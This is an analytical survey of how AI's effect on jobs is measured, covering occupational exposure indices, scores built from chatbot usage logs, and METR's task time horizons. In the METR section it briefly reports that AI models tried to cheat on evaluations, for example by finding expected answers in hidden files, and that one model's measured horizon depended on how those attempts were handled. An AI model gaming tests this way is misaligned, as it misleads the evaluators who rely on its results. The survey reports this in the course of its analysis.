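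Some of the changes look doubtful. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21, even though software transcribes speech well. The seven models are much smaller than the systems they were rating, which may have made their ratings too cautious, and nobody with experience of the occupations checked the results. The new ratings do better on one outside test. For a random pair of one physical and one non-physical task, the 2023 scores rank the non-physical task as more exposed about 82% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 87% to 92% for the new versions. Part of that advantage comes from their finer scale.

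### How far the indices agree

In their 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched five well-known indices to the same list of occupations and compared the indices with wages. One is a 2018 index by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked crowd workers how suitable each work activity was for machine learning.

| Index | Basis of the scores | Correlation with wages | Examples from its five most exposed occupations |
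|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Experts' labels for 70 occupations | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, telemarketers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | Crowd ratings of work activities | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters |
| Webb | AI patents | 0.27 | Marine engineers, astronomers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings by people and GPT-4 | 0.42 | Interpreters, writers |
| Felten and colleagues | Crowd ratings of abilities | 0.54 | Genetic counselors, actuaries |

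No occupation appears in the top five of more than one of these indices, even among the three with positive correlations, which are all about AI. The oldest index suggests that automation threatens mainly low-paid workers, while the newer ones suggest that it reaches mainly well-paid ones. Part of this difference comes from a real change in technology, since Frey and Osborne treated creativity as an obstacle to automation and language models have since learned to write.

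Averaging the indices does not obviously help. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did so, the two most exposed occupations were data entry keyers and atmospheric scientists, which have little in common except a high score on some index. In *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues are more hopeful about combining indices. They cite a study by Frank and colleagues in which single indices correlated weakly or even negatively with one another, but five together explained about 30% of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations. A combination can therefore be useful for prediction even if it is unclear exactly what it measures.

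Indices from the era of language models agree with one another much more than earlier ones do. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) used a completely different prompt from Eloundou and colleagues, but its scores correlated highly with theirs. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared 11 measures across 207 occupations and found that a single factor, roughly how much thinking work an occupation involves, accounted for 62% of the variation.

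The agreement depends partly on δ. At δ = 0.5, Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated version with context ranks occupations in nearly the same order as the 2023 ratings, with a correlation of 0.92. At δ = 0, which counts only the tasks that a chatbot can speed up on its own, the correlation falls to 0.54. The choice of rater may affect the level of the scores more than the ranking. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Its scores have the same broad relationship with general AI exposure whichever of three AI models does the rating, but some models give higher scores than others.

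The overall level of exposure is less certain still. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 score the same tasks with the 2023 rubric. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between the models was as low as 57%. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor opinion piece by one of the three researchers, adds GPT-4 to the comparison and reports that 14% to 51% of occupations had "high direct exposure", depending on the model.

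These differences can change the conclusions of employment research. When Yin and colleagues estimated how exposure affected US counties, one model's ratings gave a statistically significant negative effect, while another's gave a positive effect that was not significant. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes the study's description of the approach as "circular", because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI. According to Lund and colleagues, the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix physical and mental work.

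### Tasks that AI speeds up but does not take over

The rubric doesn't separate tasks that AI speeds up from tasks it takes over, since Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". For example, AI might cut the time a nurse needs to write up patients' records from an hour to 25 minutes, most of it spent correcting the draft, while at another hospital AI writes the records without anyone's involvement. The rubric puts both tasks in E1.

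Steele and Cruz tried to distinguish tasks that AI can speed up from tasks it can take over. They had GPT-4 also rate how much of each task a language model could automate, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They report a correlation of about 0.94 between these ratings and the exposure scores at δ = 0.5. Either the tasks that AI can speed up are nearly always ones it can take over, or GPT-4 could not make the distinction from one-sentence task descriptions. The second seems more likely, because the descriptions rarely include who has to approve the work or the consequences of a mistake.

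Speeding up a task counts toward gross hours replaced, but the exposure score is only one of the numbers needed to calculate them. If an insurance clerk spends 16 hours a week on letters, uses AI for half of them and saves 60% of the time on those, AI replaces 4.8 hours a week. The score doesn't measure how often people use AI or how much time they save beyond its threshold.

### A task that holds a job together

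A building inspector might spend 24 hours a week on reports and 16 on site visits. If the reports are E1 and the visits E0, the score is 0.60. Even if AI wrote every report instantly, the work of ten inspectors would still take at least four, because someone has to visit the sites. If cheaper inspections led customers to order two and a half times as many, all ten would keep their jobs.

Steele and Cruz use a standard economic formula to show how much the effect of better technology on output depends on how easily people and technology can stand in for each other. In their example, a firm uses 10 units of human work and 10 units of technology to produce 10 reports. If the two are hard to swap, doubling the power of the technology raises output to about 13.3 reports. If they are easy to swap, it raises output to about 14.8. The gap widens as the technology improves. Under the formula, 10 units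 of human work can never produce more than 20 reports when the two are hard to swap, however good the technology gets, but there is no limit when they are easy to swap.

An exposure score cannot show which of these cases applies, because it adds up the tasks. Mouchel and colleagues' method allows for bottlenecks within a task. For example, GPT-4 had rated firefighters' task of assessing a fire and reporting to their superiors by radio as E1, but the new models rated it as E0, since being at the fire takes most of the effort. Their formula still adds the tasks together, however. Frey and Osborne's question about whole occupations was cruder, but to answer it the experts had to consider whether one hard task would keep a person in the job. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that if tasks are not a valid way to describe most work, their analysis would "largely be invalidated".

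### Scores from 2023 in studies from 2026

The 2023 scores are still widely used. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used them throughout to measure exposure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026) used GPT-4's ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models.

The tool in the original rubric was a chatbot from the GPT-3.5 family, the only kind available in ChatGPT when the tasks were rated. Today's systems can browse the web, operate office software and carry out long tasks on their own, so some E2 tasks now belong in E1. The task list has also changed, and Lund and colleagues count twelve O\*NET updates since 2023 that added, dropped or re-rated tasks. O\*NET describes American jobs, so researchers in Denmark and Britain have had to match their countries' occupations to US ones before using the scores.

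A researcher who wants to know whether employment fell in the occupations that looked exposed in 2023 needs a score that later events could not have influenced, such as the 2023 ratings. The result may understate the effect if newer AI has spread to other occupations. The 2023 ratings are unsuitable for estimating how many workers are exposed in 2026.

### Exposure as a forecast of job loss

Frey and Osborne have said for years that readers misunderstood the 47%. In their 2018 reply to critics, they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction". It estimated what computers could do "over some unspecified number of years" and left out costs, regulation and the other factors that determine how quickly firms automate. They compare it to a hypothetical study of American jobs in 1900, when more than 40% of the workforce was in agriculture. That study would have been correct to estimate that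 machines could do most farm work, which now employs less than 2% of the workforce, but the estimate would not have implied mass unemployment. Eloundou and colleagues likewise do not predict how soon firms will adopt language models.

Frey and Osborne's 47% measures exposure to automation rather than job losses, so subtracting exposed jobs from total employment is a mistake. Payroll data are the place to look for actual losses. The figure is also hard to test because it has no date attached, so no evidence from 2026 or 2036 could show that it was wrong. Frey and Osborne encouraged the misreading by writing in their 2013 abstract that 47% of employment was "at risk", which most people would take to be about losing a job.

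## Scores built from records of AI use

An exposure score rates what AI could do. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each also built measures of work from samples of their records of what people ask AI to do. The best known is Anthropic's observed exposure, an exposure score that counts only tasks that people are recorded using AI for.

### From a conversation to an occupation

To build such a score, the company samples conversations, a program matches each one to the closest task in O\*NET, and researchers add up the tasks in each occupation. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does the matching. Its program turns each conversation and task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the task whose list is closest to the conversation's.

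Matching chats to the closest task favors tasks with general descriptions. A request to shorten a paragraph could come from a lawyer, a nurse or a student, but the closest task may well be "Edit written materials or documents". More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are matched to this task, although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that include it, according to research by Bick, Blandin and colleagues that Yin and Ogut cite. The top 5% of tasks account for 57% of AI use in the chat records, but 19% in a survey that asked workers directly. The correlation between the two sources is below 0.4.

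### Anthropic's formula, term by term

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculated observed exposure from Claude use in August and November 2025. Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula, which multiplies three terms for each task:

Task score = enough use (1 or 0) × feasible (1 or 0) × automation factor

- Enough use is 1 if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task. The minimum protects privacy and makes the result more reliable. It equals about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies about 4 million records in total.
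- Feasible is 1 if the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues put the task in E1, E2 or E3, and 0 if they put it in E0 (no exposure).
- The automation factor runs from 0.5, if Claude only ever helps a person with the task, to 1, if Claude always does the task itself.

Automation factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (automated chats + API requests) ÷ (all work chats + API requests)

Massenkoff and McCrory count all requests that software sends to Claude through its API as automation, because they usually come from companies that have built Claude into their workflows. This probably overstates automation somewhat, since a program that suggests replies to a customer service worker may also use the API, although the worker still does the task.

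An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate those shares.

The insurance clerk from the previous section spends 40% of the week on letters and 30% on checking claims. Suppose the records contain 1,000 chats about such letters, 200 of them automated, so that the automation factor is 0.6. They also contain 500 requests to check claims, all through the API, for a factor of 1. Database updates, another 10% of the week, have only 90 API requests and score zero, as do the meetings with customers, which are E0. The clerk's observed exposure is then:

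0.40 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.54

If ten more API requests for database updates arrive, that task passes the minimum and the clerk's score rises to 0.64. This is higher than the theoretical score of 0.60 because E2 tasks, such as checking claims, count for only half in the theoretical score but can count in full in observed exposure.

Use beyond the minimum does not change the score, so 100 uses count as much as 100,000. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, which means that tasks filling at least three-quarters of their time have passed the minimum. The figure is not the share of their work that Claude does or the share of programmers who use it.

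Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involved judgment calls, such as what counts as enough use and how much more weight to give automation than augmentation. They report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternative choices. The scores themselves could still change a lot, as they do for theoretical exposure.

### A filter left over from 2023

Observed exposure never counts Claude use on tasks rated E0, however common that use is. About 3% of recorded Claude use falls on such tasks. The filter probably removes some bad matches, such as a gardener's question about roses that the program matches to the task of pruning trees. But it also removes tasks that AI has become able to speed up since 2023, which a record of actual use should include.

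The filter also makes observed exposure a poor check on the 2023 scores. Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the two across 756 occupations, so the 2023 scores account for about 41% of the variation in observed exposure. Some of the correlation is automatic, because an occupation made up entirely of E0 tasks scores zero on both.

The 2023 ratings are useful for ruling tasks out, but they do little to predict which of the remaining tasks people use Claude for. In a random pair of one task with recorded use and one without, the used task has the higher 2023 rating about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks that pass the filter, the figure falls to 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Ties lower it, since only two ratings are left, but Mouchel and colleagues' newer ratings reach 60% to 64% even when rounded to the same scale.

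Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower, while the 2023 scores alone show no such relationship. This is weak support, because the projections may turn out to be wrong.

### How far use falls short of exposure

Anthropic estimates that theoretical exposure in computer and mathematical occupations is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, are in occupations with zero observed exposure.

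Some of the gap is real, because legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all keep people from using AI for a task it could speed up. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as E1, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it.

The formula creates another part of the gap. If workers used Claude for every task but always guided it themselves, their job would score only 50%. Tasks with fewer than 100 uses count as zero, and so does any work done with ChatGPT or Copilot instead of Claude. The records are from 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

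### Whose conversations a company can see

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft built a similar measure from conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. They matched the conversations to work activities and gave each occupation a score from 0 to 1 for how applicable AI is to it. Yin and Ogut put the sample at roughly 200,000 conversations from September 2024.

Both companies have data only on their own users, who differ from the workforce as a whole. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4% of US workers but account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer app and 52% of its API use. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of the workforce but 0.7% of conversations. Copilot's users resemble the workforce more closely.

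Yin and Ogut ran the same analysis of US employment from 2015 to 2024 with ten scores based on Claude or Copilot. More exposed occupations lost employment after 2022 with all ten scores, but the largest estimated loss was 1.9 times the smallest. They also compared scores that differed only in the source of the Claude records. Records from the consumer app gave a negative effect on employment, while API records gave a positive one that was not statistically significant. Both sets came from the same company, with the same models and matching program, so the difference most likely comes from who the users were.

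Reweighting the scores to match each occupation's share of the workforce reduced the estimated effect on employment by 93% for Anthropic's score and 42% for Microsoft's. The most exposed occupations changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

The reweighted ranking seems to favor occupations simply for being large, so it is not clearly the right one. Yin and Ogut note that the same correction would turn a score made only of usage shares into a measure of how many people work in each occupation. They treat the original and reweighted estimates as two ends of a range, which is more sensible than choosing either one.

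Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Between Anthropic's releases of December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. In that period Anthropic launched a coding agent, changed its prices and gained many business customers. A rising score may therefore reflect new users as well as more capable AI.

### Estimating how long a person would have taken

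*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its coding agent, Codex, sorts requests into its own categories, such as fixing bugs and drafting documents, instead of using O\*NET. It also estimates how long a person would have needed for some of the requests.

The time estimates come from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. GPT-5 mini, a small AI model, read the requests and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI. Its instructions were to leave out waiting time and the AI's own running time.

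By May 2026, 80.6% of the sampled users had made at least one request worth more than 30 minutes of human work. Since December 2025, the share with a request worth at least an hour had risen from 35.4% to 70.2%, and the share with one worth at least eight hours from 2.1% to 25.6%.

These are shares of users, not of requests, so they can rise just because people use Codex more often. If one request in a hundred is worth eight hours, someone who makes two requests a month has about a 2% chance of making at least one that large, and someone who makes thirty has about a 26% chance. Heavier use alone could produce a rise as large as the one OpenAI found, although Johnston and colleagues attribute that rise to more complex requests. The share of all requested hours that comes from large tasks would be a better measure.

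The sample is also narrow. Fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, and the time estimates exclude company accounts.

### Checking the time estimates

To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues ran the same model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its time estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty ratings. The estimates were generally longer than the fastest solvers' times, which is unsurprising because most of those solvers are competitive programmers.

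This test shows that the model can distinguish hard problems from easy ones, but not that its hour estimates are accurate. If it doubled every estimate, the correlations would stay the same, but the share of users with an eight-hour request would rise. Contest puzzles also poorly represent a full day's work on a company's software. OpenAI describes its figures as "directional rather than exact".

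Epoch AI ran into the same problem with scale when it asked three leading AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to make each change accepted into OpenAI's public Codex project. The models ranked the changes in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

There is little data on actual human times to settle such disagreements. In 2025, Anthropic estimated task lengths and time savings from 100,000 Claude conversations. It reported promising accuracy against human estimates and tracked time, but only for software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used one month of records from seven of its own technical staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), and checked its AI judge against 34 known times.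 According to Epoch AI, METR found that the judge was usually within a factor of two to three of human estimates.

An estimate that is off by a factor of two can still show a trend if the error stays constant. Epoch AI found that 8% of core contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken a person more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The rise is probably real, but the 8% depends heavily on which model makes the estimates.

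### From logged requests to replaced hours

Even a perfect time estimate would not show whether anyone used the result. The Codex estimates measure the size of the request, so a failed task counts as much as a completed one. Epoch AI's method is better in this respect because it includes only code that the project accepted. Most other work has no public record of acceptance.

Logs also don't show whether a person would otherwise have been paid to do the work. Massenkoff and McCrory count only work-related use, but the individual Codex accounts also include people working on hobbies or studying. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR gives another reason to expect overestimates. People usually work on tasks they specialize in, so they would need less time than the average experienced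 engineer whose time the judge estimates.

Chat logs can also miss replacement where it has gone furthest. If a company replaces a translator with software, the translator stops sending requests. Anthropic's records may show the company's API requests as translation work, but they don't link that work to the lost job. Yin and Ogut therefore conclude that usage data measure augmentation among current users more directly than substitution across the workforce.

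A shop owner might ask an agent to redesign a website, write a sales report and translate a product list. A model estimates that these tasks would take a person 20, 6 and 4 hours. The owner discards the redesign and would not have paid anyone to write the report, but would have hired a translator. The estimates add up to 30 hours, but AI replaced only 4 hours of paid work. To find that out, the AI company would have to ask the owner what happened to each result and who would have done the work without AI.

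## Time horizons

The evaluator METR pays people to do a fixed set of tasks and times them, rather than having an AI model guess how long a person would need. It then gives the same tasks to AI and uses the results to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI should complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. If an AI has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts it will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours.

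METR's time horizons use hours of human work to measure how difficult a task is, and an AI that passes one of METR's tests has not necessarily replaced a worker. Many people treat the chart of these time horizons as a forecast of lost jobs, which is an easy mistake to make because the unit is an hour of human work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

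### Timing people, then AI

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be training a program that sorts data into categories. Each task is self-contained, with written instructions and an automatic test of whether the result is right.

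METR pays contractors to attempt the tasks and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities.

About four people usually attempt each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate.

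METR then connects the AI to software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. The AI attempts each task about six to eight times, within a limit on time and tokens, and the automatic test marks each attempt as pass or fail. Reviewers also look for cheating, such as finding the expected answer in hidden files. METR (2026) reported that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

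### The curve and the formula

The next step is to find out how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. Alexander Barry of METR set out the model in March 2026. It amounts to:

Success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the ratio is 1 and the success rate is one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task, rather than 16 times.

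The formula depends on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same proportion as going from ten hours to twenty. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the human time cuts the odds by about a third.

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

Horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. This comes from raising 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25, to the power 1/0.6, which gives 0.099, and multiplying by 12 hours. These values are close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026.

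The slope matters more as the required success rate rises. The table compares two AIs that both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 38 minutes |

For a 99% success rate and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote for METR in January 2026 that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them flawed. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect AI would pass only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

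An AI with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the remainder. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 26 AIs, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at one task were either all passes or all failures. This consistency helps employers learn which tasks to hand over, whereas if an AI had an even chance at every task, someone would have to check all of them.

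### From minutes to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the most capable AI had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than tripling each year.

By January 2026, AI could complete so many of the tasks that METR needed harder ones. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

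Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Horizons mostly fell for older AIs and rose for newer ones, so the recent trend looked steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time with the original tasks | Doubling time with the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
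| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The numbers in the first row match partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones. The measured speed of AI progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

The larger task set was adequate for only a few months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the set had few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed, and METR needs such tasks to find the task length at which success drops to half. On May 8, 2026,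 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

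A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days in the January results for recent models. This suggests that the fast pace has continued rather than sped up further. The update also fits the estimate for Opus 4.6, since at this pace a horizon of 12 hours grows to 40 in a little over six months. Kwa wrote in January that METR's original trend would lead to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours by the middle of 2027.

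METR also tested AI on work that needs judgment, such as designing new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But it is improving on such tasks. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

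AI companies' training methods help explain the gap. The companies train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which works well for code and mathematics. METR's original tasks also need an automatic check, so they resemble the work that companies can most easily train AI to do. Kwa points out that it is hard to write gradable tasks that don't overestimate how AI will perform on real work. Horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google seem to be far shorter, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

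### How far off the hours could be

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. Removing the 34 tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the set, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to a little over 7. Most of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so Barry suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon.

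The shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizon. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its results strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. AI sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. With those failures removed, the curve got steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

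Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a more basic assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They used item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from the same answers. Here the AIs are the students and METR's 228 tasks are the questions. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs could do it, then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to show how difficulty changes with human time.

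The spline is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, long tasks are hardly harder for AI than short ones. An AI therefore needs only a small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

This spline predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. The gains were largest for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the most capable AIs, the two approaches give nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each AI's ability without converting them to human time, the rescaled plot almost exactly matched METR's chart.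 METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are inaccurate.

The spline also raises a question about the week-long horizons in METR's November update. Nguyen and Fithian used the old tasks, which stop at about 30 hours, and warn that difficulty might not keep rising steadily beyond that. If a 40-hour task is barely harder for AI than a 10-hour one, a small improvement could move the horizon from 10 hours to 40. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon would grow more slowly even if AI improved as fast as before.

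The human times are uncertain too, but METR treats each task's time as exact, even though it may come from a few people or an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then be as low as 17 or as high as 92.

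METR also discards failed attempts when it measures how long tasks take people, which can make its estimates too low. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others give up after six, the successful times suggest three hours, even though the task takes some people longer than six. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. According to Kwa, METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

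Barry's corrections mostly shorten the horizons. He estimates that 80% of the times from individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best AIs. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

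The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizon itself. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor does not change the growth rate. If the best AI's horizon grows from 5 hours to 40, it has doubled three times. If every human time should have been 2.3 times longer, the horizon grew from 11.5 hours to 92, which is still three doublings.

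However, errors that grow with task length could change the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. Most of the long tasks also have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates would distort the most recent part of the trend.

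Even a reliable trend doesn't determine future progress. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable models to METR's data that matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) that benchmark scores may show only which AI is better, not how much better. If so, we can learn little about the speed of progress from a "doubling" in time horizon.

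Lewis's objection is weaker for time horizons than for most benchmarks, because hours have a meaning outside the test. A task that takes a person eight hours costs an employer twice as much in wages as one that takes four. But the flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's spline shows that a task twice as long need not be twice as hard for AI, so growth in the horizon can overstate or understate how much AI has improved.

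### From a horizon to hours of work

Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that each step depends on the ones before it, as when a programmer fixes one fault in a complex system and the fix reveals another. A horizon of 40 hours doesn't mean that AI works on its own for 40 hours, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

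METR does not count work as a long task if people could easily divide it. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. Most office work may be of this kind. For example, the ten clerks in the first section spent 120 hours a week on 600 emails, at 12 minutes each. An AI with a one-hour horizon might be able to answer them all, in which case raising its horizon to 40 hours would not increase the amount of email work it could replace.

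An AI with a week-long time horizon has the same horizon whether a company runs one copy or 10,000, so the horizon can't be a count of workers. To calculate gross hours replaced from a horizon, someone would have to know how many tasks of each length companies give to the AI and how many of the results they use.

METR's times also overstate how long many employees would need, because its contractors start each task without any background, as a new hire or freelancer would. Suppose a software fault takes a contractor three hours to fix but would take the engineer who wrote the code one hour. An AI that fixes it has completed a three-hour task on METR's scale but saved the company one hour of the engineer's work.

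The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. They have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and none requires the AI to talk to anyone. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that AI performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. An AI might write code that passes every test but is so badly organized that the company can't use it. Kwa adds that projects lasting months usually involve collaboration, so it isn't clear what a horizon of several months would mean.

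Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, so a horizon for software can't show what share of all jobs AI could do. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. An AI with a five-hour horizon for software might therefore manage only three to eight minutes of such work. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

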